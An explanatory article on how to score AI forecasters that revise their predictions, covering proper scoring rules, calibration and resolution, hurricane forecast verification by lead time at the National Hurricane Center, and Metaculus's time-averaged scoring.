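# How to score AI forecasters that keep revising their predictions

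## What a revised forecast is and how one forecast is scored

An AI forecaster is a computer system, now usually running on a large language model, that gathers evidence about a future event and estimates its probability. People have made such forecasts on public platforms for years, and the best AI systems now perform almost as well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

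An AI forecaster can easily search the news again every hour and issue a new probability for the same event until the outcome is known. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) let AI agents revise their answers to 330 questions over three months in *FutureSim*, a test environment that replays the news of early 2026 one day at a time. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes a system called Milkyway that returns to the same open question at several checkpoints and uses its earlier notes to adjust its approach. Such systems produce a long series of forecasts for each question, and it isn't obvious how to grade the series. The last forecast comes when nearly everything is known, so it is nearly always good, and we learn little from it about the forecasts made weeks before, when somebody might have acted on them.

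### One question, two forecasters

Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens at the end. System A gives 20% for the first 60 days, 60% for the next 30 and 95% for the last 10. System B gives 50% for the first 90 days and 70% for the last 10. The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

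| What the grader scores | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last forecast | 0.0025 | 0.09 | A |
| The forecast 30 days before the end | 0.16 | 0.25 | A |
| The forecast 50 days before the end | 0.64 | 0.25 | B |
| The average over all 100 days | 0.432 | 0.234 | B |

The averages weight each forecast by the share of days it stood. For A that is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.432, and for B it is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.234. Each system's forecasts are the same in every row, so any change in which system is better comes from the scoring convention.

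If the event had not happened, the ranking in every row would reverse. B would have the better score on the last forecast (0.49 against 0.90), and A would have the better average score (0.222 against 0.274). So one question can't show which system is better under any convention. Showing that requires many questions and a convention fixed before the outcomes are known.

A **forecast path** is the series of forecasts that one forecaster issues for the same event, in order of issue. A's path is 20%, 60%, 95%. The **issue time** is when the forecaster makes a forecast, the **valid time** is the moment the forecast is about, and the **lead time** is the interval between them. A's three forecasts have lead times of 100, 40 and 10 days. **Settlement** is the moment when a question's outcome becomes fixed, and the **scheduled close** is the date, announced in advance, by which the question must settle.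 Both fall on day 100 in the example, but a question such as "Will the minister resign by 31 December?" can settle in March if the minister resigns then.

### The Brier score and the log score

For a forecast p and an outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The name comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that a forecaster who knows the scoring system may start "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he thinks will occur. His score removes the temptation, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is q and reports p. The score it should expect is

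q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, only when p = q, so a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the distribution it believes in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

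Many natural-looking scores fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) gives absolute error as an example. A forecaster that believes the probability is 70% and reports p expects an absolute error of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises, so its best report is 100%. Counting how often the forecast fell on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, since 51% and 99% get the same score.

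The leftover term q(1 − q) is a floor, the lowest Brier score anyone can expect given the evidence available on a given day. If that evidence supports a chance of 50%, the floor is 0.25. If it supports 95%, the floor is 0.0475. The floor usually drops as the event approaches and evidence accumulates, so a last forecast tends to look good whoever made it.

The other common rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

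Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A higher log score is better, and zero is perfect. The log score is also strictly proper, because the expected score q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) has its only maximum at p = q. The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98; after a forecast of 0.1% it is 0.998, hardly any worse. The log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9, and a forecast of exactly 0% scores minus infinity. On the 100-day question, B has the better daily average under both rules, with log scores of −1.12 for A and −0.66 for B.

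Published scores don't all use the same scale. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the number used here. Choe and Ramdas subtract the Brier score from 1, which makes higher better. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a panel under the World Meteorological Organization, reverses the sign of the log score, so lower is better.

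### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. Calibration alone isn't enough to judge a forecaster. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

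The difference lies in how well a forecaster separates the days on which the event happens from the days on which it doesn't. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the average Brier score so that this ability and calibration appear separately. Sort N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. For group k, let n be the number of forecasts in it, P the stated probability and f the share of events that happened, and let b be the share of events that happened overall. Then

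Average Brier score = Σ (n/N)(f − P)² − Σ (n/N)(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The sum with (f − P)² measures miscalibration, so a large value is bad. The sum with (f − b)² measures discrimination and is subtracted, so it should be as large as possible. Meteorologists call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to a question resolving. The last term, b(1 − b), is the inherent uncertainty of the events, which no forecaster can change.

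Suppose a system forecasts 20 events. It gives ten of them an 80% chance, and six happen. It gives the other ten a 20% chance, and two happen. Eight of the 20 events happen, so the overall rate is 0.4. Miscalibration is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02, discrimination is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04, and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, which equals the average of the 20 squared errors.

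Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to see where the terms come from. Each forecast is replaced by the rate at which its group's events happened, so every 80% becomes 60%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.20, and the drop of 0.02 is the miscalibration. A constant forecast of 40% scores 0.24, and the gap of 0.04 between that and the corrected forecasts' score is the discrimination.

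This also shows why resolution is harder to achieve than calibration. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can improve calibration by relabelling, for example by changing 80% to 60% if those events happened 60% of the time. But relabelling can't distinguish between two events that were given the same number. Zhu and Ebert likewise write in their notes on weather verification that statistical correction can enforce reliability (their word for calibration) but cannot improve resolution. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, citing a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that a procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run without any knowledge of the weather.

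### Skill, or better than what?

A Brier score of 0.15 is poor if the events were easy and excellent if they were coin tosses. A skill score deals with this by comparing the forecaster with a simple baseline:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill score works for any error measure on which lower is better and zero is perfect. A skill of 100% means a perfect forecast, 0% means no better than the baseline, and a negative figure means worse. In Brier's own paper, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill was 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 55%. Hurricane forecasters also rate track forecasts by skill, and Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) uses it to compare the models of the 2025 season.

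A forecast's skill, the percentage by which its error is lower than a baseline's, depends on the baseline chosen. Siegert scored a set of seasonal forecasts of European summer temperature with a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities, and their average error was 0.138. A baseline that used the long-run spread of temperatures had an error of 0.215, which gives the forecasts a skill of 36%. A baseline that also used the previous summer's temperature had an error of 0.179, which reduces their skill to 23%. Siegert recommends using as the baseline whatever forecast one would fall back on if the real one were missing, and considers the plain long-run average a poor choice in many cases.

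The scoring convention changes the result even more when a forecast is revised. Measured against a constant 50% forecast, System A has a skill of 99% on its last forecast and −73% on its daily average. System B has a skill of 64% on its last forecast and 6% on its daily average.

### What an honest revision looks like

A forecaster should revise its probability when new evidence arrives, so a revision doesn't by itself mean the earlier forecast was a mistake. But a rational forecaster can't expect its future revisions to raise or lower the probability on average.

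Suppose a forecaster gives a new drug a 60% chance of approval by the end of the year, and an inspection report on the factory comes out tomorrow. The forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the report is clean, which would raise the forecast to 72%, and a 25% chance that it is bad, which would lower the forecast to 24%. The weighted average of tomorrow's possible forecasts is 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.60, the same as today's forecast. If the average were 0.70, the forecaster would already have reason to say 70% today.

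A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. A rational forecaster's probabilities form a martingale, because today's probability of the event must equal the average of the probabilities that tomorrow's news could lead to, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. The probabilities can therefore make big jumps, but they can't drift predictably. A's climb from 20% to 95% doesn't by itself violate this property, which takes many forecast paths to test. Some methods for judging revisions rely on this property.

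The drug example also shows why scores improve with time. An honest forecaster at 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. After the report, its forecast will be either 72%, with an expected score of 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202, or 24%, with an expected score of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182. The probability-weighted average of these is 0.197. The improvement comes from the information in the report, not from greater forecasting skill.

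Language models may not revise their forecasts in this way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) presents a system that keeps a probability next to a written summary of the evidence and updates both at each step. The language model generates each new probability directly, and the paper notes that the sequence may not meet the consistency conditions of Bayesian inference, the standard rules for updating probabilities on evidence.

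### How a revision can hide an error

The simplest way to record a revision is to overwrite the old forecast. In *FutureSim*, the file that tracks the questions lists only the agent's most recent forecast for each. The agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) works in stages within a single research session. At the end of each stage, it replaces its previous probability with a new one and adds to its list of evidence. Overwriting is sensible for an agent, whose working memory is limited, and it doesn't hinder grading as long as somebody keeps a log. By reviewing whole sessions, Chai and colleagues found that forecasts generally improved from the first stage to the last. Without a log, there would be no record that A forecast 20% for 60 days.

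Even when the record of forecasts survives, people often grade only the last one. Beuoy (2026) observes in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* that the public often judges election models by their forecast from the morning of the vote, though forecasts from three to five months earlier would be more useful and a better test.

The third way is harder to spot because the average includes every forecast. Imagine a forecaster that updates once a week for 14 weeks, with a Brier score of 0.25 each time, and then hourly for the last two days, with a score of 0.01 each time. The plain average over its 62 forecasts is 0.064, which looks very good, but only because the 48 easy forecasts outnumber the 14 hard ones. If each forecast is weighted by how long it stood, the average is 0.245, barely better than always forecasting 50%. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns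 that pooling unlike cases in weather data can similarly mask variations in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions in the sample.

### Four ways to judge a path

Weather services score forecasts separately at each lead time. *Radar Maxima* (2025) does this to trace how the skill of heavy-rain forecasts changes with the hours ahead. Forecasting platforms tend to average scores over the time each forecast stood, and *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) used a "Mean Daily Brier score" averaged over all the days a question was active. A third approach scores the whole sequence of forecasts, because an average ignores order. Beuoy describes two forecasters of a basketball game who have the same average Brier score even though one keeps lagging a step behind the other. A fourth approach examines the revisions themselves. *Do Language Models Update their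 Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) checks whether a model's probability moves in the same direction as human forecasts after a piece of news, and by a similar amount.

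## Scoring each forecast at its lead time: the practice of weather services

Hurricane forecasters revised their predictions on a schedule long before AI forecasters existed. The US National Hurricane Center, which covers the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, issues a new forecast for every active storm every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strength at eight moments over the next five days. So by noon on a Tuesday, the Center has already predicted a long-lived hurricane's position at that moment eight times, first from 120 hours ahead and last from 12, and these eight predictions form a forecast path.

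The Center keeps all eight, compares each with the storm's actual position, and averages it only with other forecasts of the same lead time. The case for this is strong because late forecasts can't make up for early ones, which go into different averages. A forecaster that makes many easy hourly updates in the last two days affects only its record for those two days. Each forecast also gets its own score, so under a proper scoring rule a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes at each issue time.

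The results also help people who have to act by a deadline. An official who needs 48 hours to evacuate an island wants to know how far off 48-hour forecasts tend to be, which an average over all lead times doesn't show. The Center uses its own error records this way to draw the "cone" on its public maps, which is a chain of circles, one for each lead time. Each circle is wide enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors at that lead time over the past five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle's radius is 25 nautical miles at 12 hours, 62 at 48 hours and 200 at 120 hours (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

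### From forecast to score

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Center graded its forecasts for the 2025 season. Forecasts start from data at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. Universal Time, and have lead times of 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours. After the season, the Center's analysts review all the data on each storm and draw up a "best track", which gives the storm's position and strongest winds every six hours. The track error of a forecast is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at the time the forecast was for. The intensity error is the difference between the predicted and best-track wind speeds, in knots.

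The Center therefore scores its forecasts against best tracks that it produces itself, partly by judgement. Analysts smooth out short wobbles in a storm's path, so even a well-observed hurricane can lie five or ten miles from its best track at a given hour. This seems to matter little for seasonal averages. The UK's Met Office scores its model against the positions that warning centres report in real time, and according to its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, switching to best tracks usually makes only a minor difference.

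A forecast counts only if the best track classifies the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both at the forecast's starting time and at its valid time. This rule excludes storms that have died or turned into ordinary mid-latitude storms.

Raw error depends heavily on how hard the year's storms were to forecast, so the Center also compares its forecasts with those of a deliberately simple baseline model called CLIPER5 (from "climatology and persistence"). CLIPER5 extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, and has no information about the current state of the atmosphere. At 48 hours in 2025, the official Atlantic forecast missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average and CLIPER5 by 190.6, so the official forecast's skill was (190.6 − 53.4) ÷ 190.6, or 72%.

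The intensity forecasts show why errors should be compared with a baseline. At 48 hours the official intensity error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots, 37% larger than the average of the previous five years. But the error of the matching baseline, a climatology-and-persistence model for wind speed, was 40% larger than its own five-year average, so skill rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. The storms were harder to predict that season, when three of the five hurricanes reached Category 5.

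Some critics argue that CLIPER5 is a poor measure of difficulty and that the Center should use an average of good models as its baseline instead. In response, Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished study by the Center covering 1990 to 2009. CLIPER5's yearly errors explained 67% of the variation in the official forecast's yearly errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. They conclude that the baseline is suitable, if imperfect, for a whole season but less useful for a single storm. The study also suggests that CLIPER5 is a weaker guide to difficulty at long lead times, where difficulty varies most.

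### Comparing forecasters on the same cases

A comparison of forecasters must score them all on the same cases. The Center calls this a homogeneous comparison and publishes only this kind. It includes a model in the table only if the model was available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time, and it counts a forecast cycle only if every model in the table has a forecast for it.

In 2025, comparing forecasts on different sets of cases would have exaggerated the advantage of Google DeepMind's model, which was not yet available for the first two storms. The official 48-hour forecasts had an average error of 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 eligible cases, but 49.2 over the 135 cases used to compare them with the models. The 13 missing cases must therefore have had an average error of about 97 nautical miles. The DeepMind model's average error on the 135 cases was 41.4 nautical miles,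 which is 22% below the official figure for all cases but 16% below the official figure for the same cases.

A comparison can also be unfair if one forecast comes out later than the other. The noon forecast cycle starts from noon data, and the Center releases its forecast at 3 p.m. The noon run of the US government's global weather model finishes at about 4 p.m., too late for the forecasters to use. The Center calls such models "late" and compares its own forecasts mainly with "early" models, which are available in time.

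Most large models are late, so the Center makes early versions of them. For example, it takes the 6 a.m. run and shifts the whole forecast so that its prediction for noon matches the storm's observed position and strength at noon. The run it shifts may be up to 12 hours old.

Developers outside the Center have adopted these rules. Forecasts from DeepMind's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, arrive about six and a half hours after the time of their starting data. For its main comparisons, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the run from six hours earlier, corrected with the latest observations. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) likewise matches every forecast by storm, starting time and lead time. On 1,078 such cases from 64 storms, the Center's official 24-hour intensity forecasts had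 an error of 7.69 knots, against 8.97 for a group of neural networks that used storm data and the forecasters' written discussions.

### Two changes that stop revisions from hiding errors

The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page lists decades of changes to its procedures, two of which matter for any forecaster that keeps revising its forecasts.

The first dates from 1967. Before then, the Center counted lead time from the moment of release. A 24-hour forecast built on noon data and released at 4 p.m. was valid at 4 p.m. the next day, 28 hours after its data. The Center now counts from the time of the data, so the same forecast is valid at noon the next day. Every forecast labelled "24 hours" is now based on data from 24 hours before the time it is valid, whenever the forecaster publishes it.

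Counting lead time from the data time overstates how much notice the public gets. The Center now releases its forecasts three hours after the data time, so a "24-hour" forecast gives 21 hours of notice. This way of counting also favors slow models, which could spend hours computing and still be credited with the same lead time, but the distinction between early and late models removes that advantage. An AI forecaster that stops reading the news at noon and posts its probability at 2 p.m. raises the same two problems, so a grader needs to record both times.

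The second change concerns special advisories, which the Center issues when a storm does something unexpected or when a watch or warning has to go out between regular forecasts. Until 2005, the forecast in a special advisory replaced the regular one in the Center's database. Suppose the noon forecast was heading for a 150-mile error, the storm swerved at 4 p.m., and a special advisory cut the error to 40 miles. The record for the noon cycle would have contained only the 40-mile error. Since 2005 the Center has kept and scored the original forecast, so the 150-mile error stays in the average.

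The special advisory gets no score of its own, which is somewhat unfair to a forecaster who reacted quickly. A system that updates every hour can store each forecast under its own issue time, so that every forecast counts at its own lead time.

### The 2025 season, lead time by lead time

The Center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic tropical cyclones in 2025, compared with a long-term average of about 325. The table shows the results for the official track forecast, with errors in nautical miles.

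| Lead time (hours) | Forecasts scored | Official error | CLIPER5 error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 215 | 20.1 | 41.5 | 51.6% |
| 24 | 191 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 63.5% |
| 36 | 169 | 43.0 | 140.7 | 69.4% |
| 48 | 148 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72.0% |
| 60 | 128 | 67.5 | 239.7 | 71.8% |
| 72 | 111 | 85.2 | 293.6 | 71.0% |
| 96 | 83 | 110.5 | 381.4 | 71.0% |
| 120 | 64 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63.1% |

Error grows steadily with lead time, but skill peaks at 48 hours. Skill is lowest at 12 hours, because simple extrapolation does quite well over half a day. An average over all lead times would show neither pattern. The errors were 5% to 14% smaller than the 2020 to 2024 average at every lead time. Easy storms don't explain the smaller error at 96 hours, since CLIPER5's error there was 4% larger than usual.

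In 2025 the Center also used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time. The most successful was the average of DeepMind's ensemble, a set of forecasts the model generates from the same starting data to represent the range of possible outcomes. The next table compares that average with the official track forecast on the same cases, again with errors in nautical miles.

| Lead time (hours) | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
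|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's from 24 to 72 hours. Its lead almost disappeared at 96 hours, and the official forecast was slightly better at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, the two were level for the first day, and DeepMind's error was 27% smaller at 96 hours. The 120-hour figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, so the difference between the two oceans may be mostly due to chance.

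On Atlantic intensity, the official forecast had smaller errors than DeepMind at 12 hours (6.1 knots against 7.1) and 120 hours (20.4 against 21.9), while DeepMind had slightly smaller errors from 36 to 60 hours. The Center's forecasters could consult DeepMind's output before writing their own forecasts, so none of these results is a clean comparison between people and a machine. CIRA (2026), a Colorado State University research institute that works with the Center, reports that the two are now rebuilding the Center's consensus forecasts, which combine several models, to include DeepMind's.

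### The 2026 season so far

DeepMind has done even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for all storms up to 6 September in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track error was as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, where one of the consensus forecasts beat both. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on track in Franklin's preliminary figures in mid-October.

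By then the model had also had a notable success with Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle on 9 October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana. According to Lowry, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead, while the main physics-based ensembles put landfall a day or more too late.

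Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, though. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there, compared with an average of 14. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, gives 20 named storms and ten hurricanes for the eastern Pacific. Most of the cases in the pooled figures therefore probably come from the Pacific, where DeepMind was already well ahead at long lead times in 2025. It will remain unclear whether DeepMind has overtaken the official forecast at five days in the Atlantic at least until the Center publishes its own report on the season. Last year's report came out at the end of March.

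### Checking probabilities at two horizons

Track forecasts are scored by distance, but the Center also issues probabilities, as an AI forecaster does. Every six hours, its forecasters estimate the chance that a tropical cyclone will form in each area of disturbed weather within 48 hours and within 168 hours, in steps of 10%. The best track determines whether one formed in time, since its first tropical cyclone point marks the time of formation.

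The Center checks the two horizons separately. Pooling them could lead to the wrong corrections. Suppose it issues equal numbers of 30% forecasts at 48 and 168 hours, and storms form after 30% of the 48-hour forecasts and 50% of the 168-hour ones. The pooled rate is 40%. Correcting to that rate would raise the 48-hour forecasts, which were already accurate, and raise the 168-hour forecasts by only half as much as they need.

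Calibration differed by lead time. Cangialosi and colleagues report that in an Atlantic season with 664 outlooks, the 48-hour forecasts were generally well calibrated, though storms formed somewhat more often than forecast when the stated chance was 70% to 90%. The 168-hour forecasts were too low when the stated chance was 10% to 30%. In the eastern Pacific, with 721 outlooks, the 48-hour forecasts were again well calibrated, and the 168-hour forecasts were too low from 10% to 80%. A forecaster can see from these results that it should raise its week-ahead probabilities and leave the two-day ones mostly alone.

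A storm can form on any day, but these outlooks always cover exactly the 48 or 168 hours after the forecast, so every forecast in a group has the same amount of time to come true.

### Lead time as a unit of progress

Global weather centres use the same method on a larger scale. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) review the year's forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs a leading global model. They find that ECMWF leads national centres overall in forecasts of the upper atmosphere, based on the World Meteorological Organization's standard scores. Some other centres forecast surface conditions better, especially at short lead times.

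ECMWF also sets a level of quality and measures how many days ahead its forecasts still reach it. It judges quality by the anomaly correlation, which is high when a forecast puts unusually high and low values where they actually occurred. For every month since 1981, ECMWF has calculated the lead time at which this correlation falls below 80% for a standard measure of the large-scale flow. It plots these lead times, in days, to show its progress.

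Alet and colleagues also report their gains as lead time. Over 2023 and 2024, DeepMind's model had an average track error of 230 kilometres at five days, against 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. The ensemble's error reached 230 kilometres at about 3.75 days, so DeepMind's model was as accurate about 30 hours further ahead. For general weather, its advantage over the ensemble was 16 hours at a lead time of one day, 26 hours at three days and 30 hours at seven. ECMWF's own AI model shows a similar gain. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, its errors are 5% to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based model, and its rain forecasts gain up to a day of lead time.

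Hours of lead time gained are easy to understand but can mislead, because they depend on how steeply error rises. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official intensity error rose from 5.9 knots at 12 hours to 9.2 at 24. A model with 0.7 knots less error in that range would have gained about two and a half hours. Between 60 and 72 hours, the official error rose only from 15.1 to 15.8 knots, so the same improvement would have gained 12 hours. A large gain in lead time can come from a much better forecast or from a flat error curve, so it makes sense to publish the errors beside it.

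Haiden and colleagues also check for easy years, by comparing ECMWF's errors with those of persistence, a baseline that assumes the weather stays as it is. ECMWF's six-day errors reached their lowest values yet in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, persistence had also become more accurate, so easier weather probably contributed to the improvement. Persistence had become less accurate in the northern hemisphere, which makes the improvement there more convincing.

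### Warnings

A warning is a yes-or-no decision, and forecasters score it by counting. The detection rate is the share of events that had a warning. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed. The critical success index combines the two:

Critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

The Center uses these counts for rapid intensification, which is when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Suppose rapid intensification follows ten of 100 forecasts. A forecaster who predicts it ten times, with six hits, four false alarms and four misses, has a detection rate of 60%, a false alarm ratio of 40% and an index of 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43. A forecaster who never predicts it would be right 90% of the time but have an index of zero. The index ignores the many easy cases in which rapid intensification was neither predicted nor observed.

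Cangialosi and colleagues find that, for storms from 2023 to 2025 that intensified rapidly, the official forecast had a higher detection rate and a higher index in both oceans than the models its forecasters could consult. Alet and colleagues report that DeepMind's model raised the index to 0.5, from just under 0.3 for other individual models. They count only intensification in the first 24 hours of a forecast, so this result also covers one lead time.

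DeepMind's model gives a probability, and a user has to choose how high it must be to justify a warning. This threshold also determines the warning time. Suppose an AI forecaster puts the chance of damaging winds in a town at 15% three days ahead, 30% at 48 hours, 55% at 36 hours and 90% at 12 hours. If the town warns its residents at 50%, they get 36 hours of warning. If it warns them at 25%, they get 48 hours, but the town also issues more false alarms for storms that turn away. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so warning times are comparable only between forecasters that use the same threshold or have the same rate of false alarms.

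Missed events can also distort warning times. If a forecaster warns of two storms 40 and 36 hours ahead and misses a third, the average warning time is 38 hours if the miss is left out and about 25 if it counts as zero. The Center aims to issue a watch about 48 hours before a storm surge or tropical-storm winds arrive, and a warning 36 hours before.

### Few cases, many numbers and vanished storms

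The method needs many similar cases, and there are fewer of them at long lead times, where forecasting is hardest. In 2025 the Met Office's model had 123 North Atlantic cases to verify at the starting time, 38 at five days and 22 at seven. Its seven-day error was 1,013 kilometres, against a five-year average of 695, and the Met Office attributes the season's larger errors mainly to poor forecasts of a single hurricane, Melissa. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm are also far from independent, so even 64 cases contain less evidence than 64 independent forecasts would. The problem is worse for a forecaster of elections or court rulings, because its questions don't resemble each other as closely as Atlantic hurricanes do. Its average error at 30 days will depend heavily on the mix of questions.

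Scoring each lead time separately also leaves no single winner. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for a new version of its AI model is a grid of eleven regions by ten lead times, from 24 to 240 hours, with each cell coloured for better or worse. Anyone using such a grid to choose one model must decide which cells matter. Under a 1993 law on government performance, the US government does this in advance for the National Hurricane Center by setting targets for the 48-hour error alone. In 2025 the target for Atlantic track forecasts was 52 nautical miles, and the Center missed it by 1.4. It missed the intensity target of 10 knots by 3.7, even though its intensity skill rose that season. Choosing one lead time beforehand gives a clear verdict and stops people from picking a flattering one afterwards, but it leaves out the Center's other seven lead times. I think the grid is useful to anyone who wants to know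 what a forecaster is good at, but a nuisance for anyone running a competition.

The most serious objection is to the eligibility rule. A forecast counts only if the storm still exists at the valid time, which nobody knows when the forecast is made. Of the 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, only 64 count at five days. For the rest, either the system was no longer a tropical cyclone by then or the forecast did not extend that far.

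Scoring position only when the storm survives doesn't distort the forecast of position. Let s be the chance that the storm survives and D the expected error if it does. The forecaster's expected penalty is s × D, and it can't change s, so it does best by minimizing D. But the penalty doesn't depend on what the forecaster says about s. Suppose ten of 20 storms die within five days. A model that forecasts all 20 to survive gets the same track error as one that correctly forecasts the ten deaths, provided they place the survivors equally well. Track error can also miss the opposite mistake. In a homogeneous comparison, a model that wrongly forecasts a storm's death has no position to score, so that case is dropped for every model, including those that got it right.

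Weather services deal with this by separately scoring whether the model keeps the storm. Next to its track errors, the Met Office publishes a detection rate, the share of cases in which its model still had the storm. For the northern hemisphere in 2025, the rate fell from 98% at a lead time of one day to 92% at seven days. It reflects storms the model lost, but not storms it wrongly kept. Alet and colleagues go further. Besides "paired" tests, which cover only cyclones that have already formed, they run "unpaired" tests that also assess whether the model correctly predicts the formation and development of new ones.

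## Scoring every day a forecast stood: the practice of forecasting platforms

The National Hurricane Center can score each lead time separately because its forecasts come out on a fixed schedule and hurricanes resemble each other. Users of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, however, post and revise forecasts whenever they like, on questions that range from next month's petrol price to a Moon landing before 2030. Most platforms therefore give each forecaster one score per question, the **time-averaged score**, which is averaged over the time the question was open.

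The argument for scoring every day a forecast stood is that people may act on a published probability at any time until its author replaces it. A forecast of 20% that stood for 60 days informed or misled readers throughout, so it should count for all 60 days. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* describes the time-averaged Brier score as the one you would see if you picked a random moment while the question was open.

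The other argument for time-averaged scores is that they encourage people to update. Metaculus says it uses them for this reason, since updating helps it give the public accurate forecasts in real time. Forecasters would gain nothing by correcting their first forecast if only that one counted, or by forecasting before the final day if only the last one did.

Weighting by time also keeps a burst of late updates from hiding early errors, and the average stays proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* suggests thinking of each day, or even each second, as a separate question. If the weights are fixed in advance, the best report at every moment is the probability the forecaster believes. (To keep them fixed, Metaculus counts the days after an early settlement as zeros.)

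### How Metaculus calculates a score

Metaculus carries each forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, and weights it in proportion to how long it stood. A forecast left up for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one left up for a day.

The **baseline score** compares the forecaster with chance, which on a yes-no question means a constant forecast of 50%. It is a log score, rescaled so that 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. If p is the probability given to what happened,

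Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) ÷ ln 2

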